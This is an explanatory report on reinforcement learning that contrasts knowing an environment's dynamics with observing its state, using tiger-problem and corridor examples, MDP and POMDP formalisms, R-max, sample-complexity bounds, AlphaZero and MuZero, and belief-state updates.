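# Known and unknown environments in reinforcement learning, and how knowing the dynamics differs from observing the state

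## What an agent needs to know to choose an action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program, or any other system that takes in information from its surroundings, called its environment, and acts on them. Researchers classify environments by the difficulties they pose. One of the oldest questions is whether the agent can observe the situation it is in, and another is whether it knows what its actions will do. People easily confuse the two questions because an agent that lacks either kind of information is unsure what will happen next.

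According to *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on computational agents, what an agent does at any moment depends on its prior knowledge, its history of interaction with the environment, its goals, and the actions it can carry out. Two deterministic agents that match on all four should behave alike. An agent can have the rules of its environment from the start, as prior knowledge, or work them out from its history. It must nearly always work out its present situation from its history, because the situation keeps changing.

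### A room with two doors

A version of the tiger problem can introduce the vocabulary. An agent stands in a room with two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. It gains 10 points for finding the treasure, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 for listening. Opening a door ends the round, and a new round begins with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. For now, the doors are glass, so the agent can see where the tiger is.

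A *state* is a description of the situation that contains everything the agent needs to predict what follows from each action. The two states here are tiger on the left and tiger on the right. The *transition function*, also called the *dynamics*, gives the probability T(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to the next state s'. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so T(left|left, listen) = 1. Opening a door starts a new round, so T(left|left, open) = ½. The *reward function* R(s,a) gives the points that action a earns in state s. An *observation* is what the agent perceives after it acts. If the doors are glass, the agent sees the tiger, so it knows the state. If the doors are wooden, it hears only a growl, which may seem to come from the wrong side.

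The *history* is the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Such a policy can be very large. Listening ten times at a wooden door can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories. In the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (4th ed., 2021), Russell and Norvig say that a table of actions for every possible sequence of inputs in chess would have at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. An agent that observes the state can forget the rest of its history, because by the definition of a state nothing earlier would improve its predictions. Its policy only has to map states to actions, which for the glass doors takes a table with two rows.

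### The two formal models

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T is the transition function, and R is the reward function. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward is multiplied by γ once for each step the agent waits for it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP, the agent always observes the state.

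Presentations differ a little. The lecture slides *Partially-Observable MDPS (POMDPs)* add a start state and write the reward as R(s,a,s'), so that it depends on where the action leads. Averaging over the next states turns this into the shorter form:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$$

The longer form, R(s,a,s'), is more careful when the agent does not know T. An agent can know that meeting a tiger gives a reward of −100 without knowing which of its actions lead to meeting one. Writing the reward only as R(s,a) builds part of the dynamics into it.

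A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, b₀, γ). It is an MDP in which the agent doesn't observe the state directly. It adds a set Ω of possible observations, an observation function O(o|s',a), which gives the probability of perceiving o after action a has led to state s', and a probability distribution b₀ over the starting state. *Partially Observable Decision Processes*, also from Poole and Mackworth's book, describes a POMDP as an MDP combined with a hidden Markov model, which is a model of a hidden state that changes over time and produces noisy signals. With wooden doors, O gives the probability that the growl comes from the tiger's true side. Because the agent can't see the state, it has to choose actions based on its history, or on its *belief state*, the probability distribution over hidden states that the history supports.

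### What the Bellman equation computes

In an MDP the best policy follows from the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

V*(s) is the total reward, discounted for delay, that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and always chooses the best action. Each action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted V* of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and V*(s) is the largest of these action values. Because the calculation depends on the V* of other states, which are also unknown, doing it once is generally not enough. One standard method starts with every state's value at zero, calculates new values from the current ones, and repeats until the values stop changing.

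For the glass doors with γ = 0.95, the first pass gives a value of 10 in both states, the second gives 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5, and the third gives 28.525. The values converge to 200, the solution of V = 10 + 0.95V. With that value for both states, opening the treasure door is worth 10 + 0.95 × 200 = 200, listening is worth −1 + 190 = 189, and opening the tiger's door is worth −100 + 190 = 90.

Nobody can calculate the sum or draw up the table of best actions without T. Once the table exists, the agent looks up the state s in it to find the best action. An agent that doesn't know s may not know which row to read, even if the table is perfect.

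Guessing the row is a poor remedy because the agent would never listen, since opening the treasure door has a higher value than listening in both rows. But when the doors are wooden and growls are fairly reliable, listening first is sensible. The table's values are calculated for an agent that always sees the tiger and gains nothing from finding out where it is, so an agent that cannot see the state needs a different calculation.

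An agent without T cannot do this calculation, but it may still learn to act well. Russell and Norvig note that a "model-free" agent can learn from experience which action is best in a situation without ever learning exactly how the action changes the environment. It needs enough experience to replace the calculation.

### What an agent can lack

Four pieces of the POMDP can be missing from an agent's knowledge:

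- the transition function: the agent sees the tiger through the glass but does not know which handle opens which door;
- the current state: it knows the handles and has no idea where the tiger is;
- the observation function: it hears a growl and does not know how often growls mislead;
- the reward function: it does not know what the treasure is worth, or whether the tiger bites.

The fourth edition illustrates the reward gap with a taxi driver, who usually does not know whether a new passenger wants a fast or a leisurely ride and must find out by dealing with the passenger. The book also distinguishes the "transition model", which is knowledge of how the world changes, from the "sensor model", which is knowledge of how the world shows up in the agent's inputs. An agent needs both to keep track of what it cannot see. The book's definition of a known environment mentions only the outcomes of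 actions, so read strictly, it does not require the agent to know the sensor model. From here on, this report focuses on the transition function and the current state, and treats the observation and reward functions as known.

### Chance and ignorance

An environment is known to an agent that has the right probabilities for its outcomes, even if the agent cannot predict which outcome will occur. For example, someone who knows that each face of a fair die has probability 1/6 learns nothing more about the die by rolling it, though each roll is random. A machine with unlabelled buttons may be deterministic and still unknown to the person using it. *Intro to AI Rational Agents*, a set of course notes, says that where the physics is known, the agent has the transition model, "even if stochastic", and can plan with it.

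Randomness and ignorance can give an agent the same odds on a single trial. Suppose one machine has a button that pays out a coin on half of all presses, at random, and the agent knows this. A second machine has two unlabelled buttons, and the agent knows that one pays a coin every time and the other never pays, but not which is which. For the agent, the first press on either machine has a ½ chance of paying. After one press of the second machine, the agent knows which button pays, while the chance at the first machine is still ½. Over ten presses, the first machine pays five coins on average. The second pays nine and a half, because the agent gets half a coin on average from the first press and one from each of the other nine. Trying actions to learn what they do can therefore be worthwhile in an unknown environment, but it teaches the agent nothing when it already knows the odds.

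The distinction between chance and hidden state is less firm. In *Intelligent Agents*, from the first edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) called poker deterministic for an agent that can keep track of the order of the cards in the deck, and nondeterministic for one that cannot. Poole and Mackworth go further in *Agent Design Space*. When the world is partially observable, they write, a random system can be modelled as a deterministic one in which the effect of an action depends on some feature the agent does not observe. A die roll, for example, can be treated as a number that is already fixed but hidden from the agent. The choice between "chance" and "hidden state" is therefore partly a matter of convenience. It is harder to say whether unknown rules can be rewritten in the same way.

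### The textbook distinction and its history

The best-known statement of the difference between known and unknown environments is in the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The distinction "refers not to the environment itself but to the agent's (or designer's) state of ..." about the environment's "laws of physics". In a known environment, the outcomes of all actions, or their probabilities, are given. In an unknown one, the agent has to learn how the environment works before it can decide well. Russell and Norvig treat this as separate from whether the environment is fully or partially observable. In their example of solitaire, the player knows the rules but can't see the face-down cards. In their example of a new video game, the screen shows everything, but the player doesn't yet know what the buttons do.

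They therefore leave known and unknown out of their table classifying ten familiar tasks, from crossword puzzles to taxi driving. But observability arguably isn't a property of the environment alone either. A poker player who uses a hidden camera to see other players' cards can observe more of the game than an honest player can. The 1995 text even described an environment as accessible "to that agent".

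A *task environment* consists of a performance measure, an environment, and the agent's actuators and sensors. The specification of the task therefore settles what the agent can observe, but it doesn't include what the agent knows. This distinction seems right, because an agent can make an unknown environment known by learning, without changing the task. Making a partially observable task fully observable generally requires better sensors, which makes it a different task.

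The 1995 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* listed five properties of environments: accessible or inaccessible (the older word for observable), deterministic or nondeterministic, episodic or nonepisodic, static or dynamic, and discrete or continuous. It had no entry for known and unknown, although it already listed the agent's knowledge of the environment as one of the four things a rational choice depends on. The third edition (2010) includes the entry in its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, and the fourth edition repeats it almost word for word.

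The second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2003, appears to have listed six properties of environments, including single-agent versus multiagent as a new one but not known versus unknown. If so, the third edition added the known/unknown distinction. The preface to the third edition lists more emphasis on partially observable and nondeterministic environments among the major changes, but does not mention known and unknown environments. The table of contents does separate the two problems, with one section on searching with partial observations and the next on unknown environments.

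Because the definition includes the words "or designer's", an environment can count as known even when the agent contains no transition function. For example, a designer who knows the dynamics can solve the Bellman equation in advance and install only the resulting table. *Designing Agents*, also from Poole and Mackworth, warns against confusing what an agent knows with what its designer knows, and gives the thermostat as an example of a highly specialised agent whose designer may have done most of the work.

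Designers can build fixed rules into an agent before it starts, but they usually cannot do the same with the current state, because the state changes as the agent acts and a description written beforehand soon goes out of date. The 1995 edition warns programmers who write both the simulator and the agent not to let the agent read the simulator's state variable, because the agent must build its own version of the state from what it perceives.

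The exception is an environment in which nothing happens by chance and which the designer knows completely in advance, including its starting state. The third edition notes that an agent there can simply act correctly without perceiving or learning anything, but it calls such agents fragile and gives the dung beetle as an example. The beetle digs its nest, lays its eggs, and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

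## Known and unknown dynamics, and the degrees between them

An agent can know something about the outcomes of its actions without knowing all the probabilities. An engineer may have a program that simulates a factory but be unable to write down the probability of any outcome. A robot's designer may know exactly how the wheels respond to a command but not where people will put chairs.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sorts learning problems by how the agent gets its data. The agent may be able to query a simulator, have to act in the environment, or have only a record of past actions. The table below adds agents that start with some or all of the rules, and separates environments that restart from those that don't.

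| What the agent has | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The full table of probabilities | Calculate the best policy without acting | Nothing, except perhaps computing time |
| A simulator that answers for any state and action | Try any action in any state, as often as it likes | The probabilities themselves, which it must estimate |
| An environment that restarts after each episode | Repeat its mistakes and learn from them | A choice of where to begin |
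| A single run | Learn from whatever happens | Any way back, unless the environment offers one |
| A record of past actions | Estimate the outcomes of actions in the record | The ability to try anything else |
| The rules for part of the environment | Calculate that part and learn the rest | The rules for the rest |

A simulator comes closest to the full table, because the agent can repeat an action in the same state until the frequencies of the outcomes settle near the true probabilities. This is harder in an environment that restarts, because the agent has to reach a state before it can try anything there.

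### Planning with the table

Suppose a corridor leads to the room with the glass doors. The agent loses 1 point for walking to the room, and because the floor is slippery, one attempt in five fails. In the room, it can take the treasure by opening the door it sees the treasure behind, and it then returns to the corridor. If we leave out the tiger's door for now, the full table has four rows.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
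|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Wait | 0 | Corridor |
| Corridor | Walk | −1 | Room (0.8) or corridor (0.2) |
| Room | Wait | 0 | Room |
| Room | Take the treasure | 10 | Corridor |

*Value iteration* repeats the Bellman calculation, starting with all values at zero. With γ = 0.9, only the immediate rewards count on the first pass, so the room is worth 10 and the corridor is worth 0, because waiting there earns 0 and walking loses a point. On the second pass, which uses those values, walking is worth −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 6.2, which is better than waiting, and the room is still worth 10. On the third pass, the corridor is worth −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6.2) = 7.316 and the room is worth 10 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 15.58. The values settle at about 36.05 for the corridor and 42.44 for the room.

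The treasure is one step from the corridor, and it took one extra pass to affect the choice made there. If the treasure were 30 steps away, it would take about 30 passes.

Chen and colleagues prove that each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. To get within ε of the right answer takes at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{\text{initial error}}{\varepsilon}$$

passes, which comes to 61 for the corridor problem if ε = 0.1. The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, although each pass takes longer when there are more of them. With 100 states, 4 actions and rewards between 0 and 1, a pass needs at most 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 multiplications, and 47 passes are enough. An ordinary laptop can do these two million or so multiplications in well under a second, and the agent doesn't have to try a single action.

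### Learning without the table: R-max

Now remove the last column of the table. The agent still sees which state it is in and knows the rewards, but it doesn't know where its actions lead. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published an algorithm for this situation, called R-max, in the early 2000s. With known rewards it works as follows:

1. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state.
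2. Once a state-action pair has m tries, the agent treats it as "known" and uses the observed frequencies as its transition probabilities.
3. The agent assumes that every other pair leads to an imaginary paradise, which pays the highest possible reward at every step forever.
4. It runs value iteration on this partly imaginary table and follows the resulting policy until another pair becomes known. Then it recalculates.

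The highest reward in the corridor problem is 10, so paradise is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Let m = 5. At the start, the agent values waiting in the corridor at 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90 and walking at −1 + 90 = 89. It therefore waits five times and finds that waiting leaves it in the corridor. The value of waiting then falls to 0.9 × 89 = 80.1, so the agent starts to walk. Whenever it gets to the room, it takes the treasure, because it values that at 100 and waiting there at 90.

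Suppose four of its first five walks succeed. The agent now estimates the chance of success at 0.8, which is correct, and it has taken the treasure four times. After one more trip, taking the treasure is also known, and only waiting in the room is still unknown. The agent still values waiting there at 90, against about 80 for taking the treasure again, so it walks back to the room and waits five times without reward. All four pairs are now known, so paradise is no longer part of the calculation. Value iteration gives 36.05 and 42.44, as it did with the full table.

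If the last two walks succeed at the first attempt, all this takes 22 steps and earns 43 points. An agent that had the table from the start would average about 83 points in the same time. The difference of 40 points is the *regret*, the reward an agent loses while it learns.

The agent never needs to try the tiger's door. It knows that opening the door gives a reward of −100, so even if the door led to paradise, opening it would be worth only −100 + 90 = −10. If the agent did not know the rewards, it would be as optimistic about this door as about everything else and would have to open it at least once.

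R-max works because an agent that follows it either earns well or learns something. The agent gives unknown pairs the highest value they could have, so the value it calculates for its current state is not much lower than the true V*. If its policy is unlikely to reach an unknown pair soon, it will mostly meet pairs it has already measured, so it will earn about as much as it calculated, which is at least close to V*. If the policy is likely to reach an unknown pair, the agent will probably add to one of its counts. With S states and A actions, it can do that at most m × S × A times before every pair is known, so it can't keep earning badly forever. In the corridor problem, that limit is 20.

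This guarantee compares the agent's performance with the best it can do from its current situation. It doesn't protect against mistakes the agent can't undo, because the best the agent can do after such a mistake may be very little.

Five tries are also too few in practice. If the true chance of success is 0.8, five tries give exactly four successes only 41% of the time. The standard error of the estimate after m tries is √(0.16/m), so reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600 tries.

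### What ignorance costs in trials

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, calculated the price for an agent that has a simulator. Their algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often, uses the frequencies as its table, and then runs value iteration. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the number of samples it needs to get every action's value right to within ε is of the order of

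$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 4 × 10⁷ samples, or 100,000 for each state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An agent with the full table needs no samples. Collecting all 4 × 10⁷ would take about 15 months for a robot running one trial per second, and 40 seconds for a simulator producing a million outcomes per second.

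The formula includes S and A because every state-action pair needs its own samples. It includes ε² because halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many samples. The remaining factor, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, which is ten in this case. A simple proof allows for the largest possible error at each of those steps and gives a bound with this factor to the fourth power. Azar and colleagues reduced the fourth power to a third by showing that the variance of the total reward limits the combined error. In this example, that reduces the number of samples by a factor of ten.

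They also claimed that no algorithm could do better than this order. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, found gaps in a 2013 version of that proof. They gave a new proof for agents that decide in advance how many samples to take of each pair, and showed that estimating the table and then planning with it achieves the same order. For agents that choose their samples as they go, the best proven lower bound is still smaller by a logarithmic factor.

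Bounds of the same order can still differ greatly in size. For this example, Zurek and Chen's formulas guarantee with 95% confidence that about 6 × 10¹¹ samples are enough to find a policy within 0.1 of the best, while their lower limit for the hardest problems of this size is only about 4,000. So 4 × 10⁷ is a poor forecast of how long a simulator would need to run. The formula is more useful for comparisons. For example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 with the same ε multiplies the number of samples needed by about a thousand.

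An agent without a simulator has to learn from its own episodes, and it loses reward while it learns. Most of the analysis of this case builds on an algorithm called UCBVI, which resembles R-max but has no threshold at which a state-action pair becomes known. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Closing the Log Gap*. Before each episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and adds to each pair's reward a bonus that shrinks as the pair's count grows. It then works backwards from the last step to find the best policy for these inflated rewards, and follows that policy until the episode ends.

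Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, found the order of the regret that the best possible algorithm must accept on the hardest problems. Over K episodes of H steps each, it is, apart from logarithms,

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\; HK\right\}$$

HK is the most an agent could lose, since it can earn at most 1 point per step. With 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of ten steps, the two terms are equal at 4,000 episodes. With fewer episodes, the formula gives only this maximum loss. After 400,000 episodes it gives an average loss of 1 point per episode out of a possible 10, and after 4 × 10⁷ it gives 0.1. These figures again leave out constants and logarithms. The original analysis of UCBVI guaranteed the best order only after S³AH³ episodes, which is 4 × 10⁹ in this example. Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement by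 modifying a related algorithm called MVP.

They also point out that a simulator would not reduce the order of the number of samples needed to find a good policy in this setting. This is surprising because an agent with a simulator can jump straight to any state, while an agent without one has to reach it through its own actions. One reason is that the agent without a simulator only has to do well from where its episodes begin. If it can hardly ever reach a state from there, it loses little by knowing nothing about that state.

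The formula describes the worst case, and some environments are much easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how random the environment is. If it is almost deterministic, the regret stops growing at around SAH² (40,000 points in the example), apart from logarithmic factors, however many episodes the agent plays. An agent can learn the outcome of a deterministic action in one try, but it may need thousands of tries to estimate a probability. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) gives tighter bounds for MVP that account for how much worse the other actions are than the best one.

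In the latest refinement, Zamir and colleagues removed the logarithms from the main term of the expected regret bound, which is now √(H³SAK) up to a constant. The bound also has a second term, of order H³S²A(log K)². In the running example, this term stays larger than the main term until about 7 × 10¹⁵ episodes, ignoring constants. Removing the logarithms therefore completes the theory for very long runs but would make little difference to anyone training an agent.

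UCBVI and MVP both estimate the dynamics, although an agent can learn good actions without doing so. According to Chen and colleagues, algorithms that estimate the dynamics can achieve the best possible order for the number of trials needed, whether they learn from a simulator, live episodes or past records. Standard versions of Q-learning, which learns the values of actions directly, fall short of that order in some cases, but they need less memory because they don't have to store a table of estimated dynamics.

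### A single run

An agent that walks into a dead end can lose the rest of its run if the environment never restarts, but at most the rest of the episode if it does. Loxley (2025), in *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration*, gives the example of a 25-square maze with three traps. An agent that has to learn the whole maze must explore the traps eventually, but it should leave them until last.

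The agents that Loxley studies have a limited number of steps to learn as much as possible about the transition probabilities, which they estimate from counts. The smallest example has two states and two actions. In the first state, one action keeps the agent there and the other sends it to the second state, from which it can never return. For a run of 20 steps, the best policy is to stay in the first state for six steps and leave on the seventh. A greedy agent, which always picks the action that is expected to give the most information immediately, learns less overall.

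An agent probably could not find such a policy by itself. Loxley chooses when to depart by simulating many runs, using the same transition probabilities that the agent is supposed to be learning. The policy shows what good exploration would look like, but calculating it requires a simulator, which an agent with only one run doesn't have.

### Rules known in part

Designers often know some of the rules very well. Shelton (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning with Partially Known World Dynamics*, objects that a POMDP makes them specify either all of the dynamics, which leaves nothing to learn, or none. His alternative, the *partially known Markov decision process* (PKMDP), splits the state into a part x, whose dynamics the agent knows, and a part s, whose dynamics it doesn't know. The agent can't directly observe either part, so "known" refers only to the dynamics.

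Two further variables connect the parts, with y carrying the effect of the unknown part on the known part and z carrying the effect in the other direction. In Shelton's example of a robot, x is the robot's own position and speed, and s is everything about the obstacles around it. The variable y might be whether an obstacle has just stopped the robot, and z might be the robot's position. Formally, the model is a tuple of eight items: the sets of possible values for s, y, z, x, the observations and the actions, together with the probabilities and the rewards. If s, y and z can each take only one value, nothing is left to learn and the model becomes an ordinary POMDP for planning. If x and the observation just copy y, all the real dynamics are in s and the agent has to learn everything.

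The agent learns from repeated episodes, and after each one it gets to see the values that y and z took. To judge a new policy, it looks back at its old episodes and gives more weight to those that the new policy would have made more likely. The probability of an episode is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{episode}\mid\pi) = U(s,y,z)\times K(y,z,x,o,a,\pi)$$

U contains all the unknown rules, and K contains the known rules and the policy π. The weight is the episode's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. U cancels out because it is the same in both. The agent can therefore compare policies without working out the unknown rules, and it doesn't need episodes to estimate the rules it already knows.

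Shelton tested this on two small problems, giving the agent more of the rules in some versions than in others. In one problem, a cart on a line of seven positions picks up a box at the left end and earns a point for each box it delivers to the right end. The agent sees the cart's position but not whether it is loaded, and it has one bit of memory that it can set or clear. In the other problem, the agent clears debris from a pipe with three sections and sees only the section next to it. Over ten runs of each version, agents with more of the rules learned faster. The biggest gain with the cart came from telling the agent how its memory bit worked.

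The cart problem gives the more convincing evidence. All versions of the agent received the same information during and after each episode, so only the rules they were given could explain the difference. In the pipe problem, the better-informed agents also received extra readings after each episode, such as which sections had been clogged, and part of their advantage may have come from these readings.

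### Known rules, unknown consequences

An agent with the full table had nothing left to learn in the corridor and the room, but in a large environment an agent can know T perfectly and still not know V*, because the calculation is too long to finish. Chess, for example, has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer that updated 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years for a single pass of value iteration.

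In 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by reinforcement learning. David Silver and his colleagues gave it the rules of each game, but no human games and no advice about good moves. AlphaZero used a neural network that took in a position and estimated how good each move was and who was likely to win. To choose a move, it searched ahead, using the rules to work out which position each move would lead to and the network to evaluate what it found. It learned by playing against itself. After each game, training moved the network's estimates closer to the results of the searches and of the game. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

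AlphaZero used these training games to approximate V*, not to learn the rules of chess. The rules determine V*, but nobody can calculate it from them.

The rules of chess aren't quite the full dynamics of the environment. The position a player faces on its next turn also depends on the opponent's reply, and the rules determine only which replies are legal. AlphaZero's search modeled the opponent as choosing moves the same way AlphaZero did.

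In 2019, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described a successor, MuZero, which searched ahead without being given the rules. One neural network turned the current position into a list of numbers. A second took those numbers and a possible move, and predicted the next position's numbers and any reward. A third estimated the best move and the likely result from the numbers. The researchers trained the three networks together to predict rewards, results and good moves. They didn't require the numbers to describe the board, so MuZero learned only as much of the dynamics as it needed to choose moves.

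The game program gave MuZero the legal moves at each real turn and determined who had won. But when MuZero looked ahead, it had to rely on what it had learned. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games.

The comparison suggests that having the rules made little difference to how well the programs played in the end. Both programs could play millions of games against themselves, limited only by computing time, and the board games they played involve no chance, which makes the rules relatively easy to learn. Not having the rules would probably be a much greater disadvantage for a robot that needs a second for each trial and can break.

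Chen and colleagues describe the central aim of reinforcement learning as finding a good policy from samples, without direct access to an accurate description of the environment. This fits R-max and MuZero, but AlphaZero had an accurate description and still learned by reinforcement. So learning by trial and error doesn't imply that the environment was unknown. The agent may have had all the rules but too little time to work out their consequences.

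## Hidden state when the rules are known

An agent facing the wooden doors knows all the rules and could easily do the arithmetic, but it can't see the tiger. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard account of this *two-door problem*, usually called the tiger problem. The payoffs are the same as for the glass doors, and a growl comes from the tiger's true side with probability 0.85. The agent knows these numbers, so it has nothing to learn about how the room works, but it still has to find the tiger again in every round.

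### Updating a belief

Suppose the agent has a belief state b, takes action a, and then perceives o. It can work out its new belief b' in two steps. First it predicts where the action has led, using the transition function. The probability of being in s' is the sum, over every state s it might have started from, of T(s'|s,a) × b(s). Then it multiplies each prediction by O(o|s',a), the probability of perceiving o in that state. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

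$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_{s} T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}$$

The denominator is the numerator summed over all s', which equals the probability of perceiving o. The formula is Bayes' rule with the prediction as the prior.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row and a goal in the third. When the agent tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If a wall is in the way, it stays where it is. It can perceive only whether it has reached the goal. It is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal squares.

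| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Belief after perceiving no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Belief after a second move east and no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

An agent can't track a hidden state exactly unless it knows the rules, because both T and O appear in the formula. If the agent in this example wrongly thought that its moves never failed, it would be certain after the second move that it was in square 4, when the true probability is only 74%. It would have perceived the same things as the agent that knew the rules, so the error would come from its mistaken belief about its moves.

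An agent that sees the state directly doesn't need T to know where it is. For example, it can see a pair of unlabelled levers without knowing what either does. It needs T when it has to infer the state from incomplete or noisy observations. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking vehicles and robots, has the same requirement. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Slade, Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2018) notes that the filter uses given transition and observation models, and that it updates a bell-shaped belief exactly if the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian. Some beliefs are not bell-shaped, such as that of an office robot described by Kaelbling and colleagues, which is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A single bell curve would put its best guess somewhere between the two floors.

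### Why the belief can replace the history

Two agents with different histories can have the same belief state. If they take the same action, they have the same chance of each reward and each observation, because these depend only on the hidden state and the action. If they then receive the same observation, the update gives them equal beliefs again. Neither agent could therefore do better by remembering how it arrived at its belief. Statisticians call a summary of the history with this property *sufficient*.

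In the two-door problem, a growl from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A growl from the right divides them by the same number. The order of the growls therefore doesn't matter, and the agent needs to track only the *lead*, which is the number of growls from one side minus the number from the other. The 1,024 possible histories of ten listens produce 11 different beliefs.

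The agent needs to track more than the most likely state. The tiger is most likely on the left after either one growl or three from that side, but opening the right door is worth −6.5 points after one growl and 9.4 after three.

The agent always knows its own belief, even when it doesn't know the state. It can therefore treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observable MDP, called the *belief MDP*. The reward for an action is its average reward over the states the agent might be in. The next belief depends on what the agent happens to perceive, so the Bellman equation takes an average over observations:

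$$V^*(b) = \max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

Here b with the subscripts a and o is the updated belief after taking action a from belief b and observing o. The best policy for this MDP, combined with the belief update, is also best for the original POMDP.

Under this equation, listening is worthwhile because it moves the agent to a belief from which it can expect more reward. The table for the glass doors couldn't capture this benefit. Kaelbling and colleagues emphasise that the model doesn't divide actions into those that gather information and those that change the world, because most actions do some of both. For example, a robot that drives into a dead end changes its position and also learns from the crash.

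### When to open a door

At the start of a round, opening either door is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−100) = −45. After one growl, opening the door on the other side is worth 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−100) = −6.5. If the growls agree twice, the probability that they are right rises to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2} \approx 0.970$$

and opening is worth about 6.7.

To choose a rule, the agent also has to count the cost of listening. Suppose it plays a single round, doesn't discount, and can listen as often as it likes. On average, each growl moves the lead 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 towards the tiger's true side. An agent that stops at a lead of three stops on the correct side with probability 0.9945 and on the wrong side with probability 0.0055. Its average final lead towards the true side is therefore 3 × (0.9945 − 0.0055) ≈ 2.97, and getting there takes 2.97/0.7 ≈ 4.24 listens. The same calculation works for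 any lead:

| Lead at which the agent opens | Chance of the treasure | Value of opening | Average number of listens | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 96.98% | 6.68 | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 99.45% | 9.40 | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 99.90% | 9.89 | 5.70 | 4.19 |

The best rule is to open at a lead of three. Opening is then worth 9.4 points, and the treasure is worth 10, so perfect information could add only 0.6 points, which is less than the 1 point lost by listening again.

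The answer changes if the rounds repeat and the agent discounts later rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should open at a lead of two in this case. With γ = 0.95, opening at a lead of two is worth about 19.4 from the start, and opening at a lead of three about 16.3. Extra listening now has a second drawback, because it delays every later round. Even without discounting, opening at a lead of two earns about 1.08 points per step over many rounds, against 0.98 for a lead of three.

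With the same γ and payoffs, the value was 200 when the doors were glass. Hiding the tiger reduces that value by about nine-tenths, even though the agent knows every rule and plays as well as possible. More accurate hearing could recover some of this loss, but better knowledge of the rules couldn't. Less accurate hearing would increase the loss. Kaelbling and colleagues report that if growls indicate the correct door only 65% of the time, the agent has to hear five more growls from one door than from the other before it opens a door.

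Once the designer has worked out the rule, the agent doesn't need to calculate probabilities. It can keep a count that goes up for a growl on the left and down for one on the right, open a door when the count reaches 2 or −2, and start again from zero. But the designer needed the observation function to find the threshold of 2.

### The price in computation

The two-door problem is easy because only a few beliefs matter. In general, a belief can be any set of probabilities that adds up to 1, so there are infinitely many beliefs, and value iteration can't go through them one by one as it did with the states in the corridor and the room.

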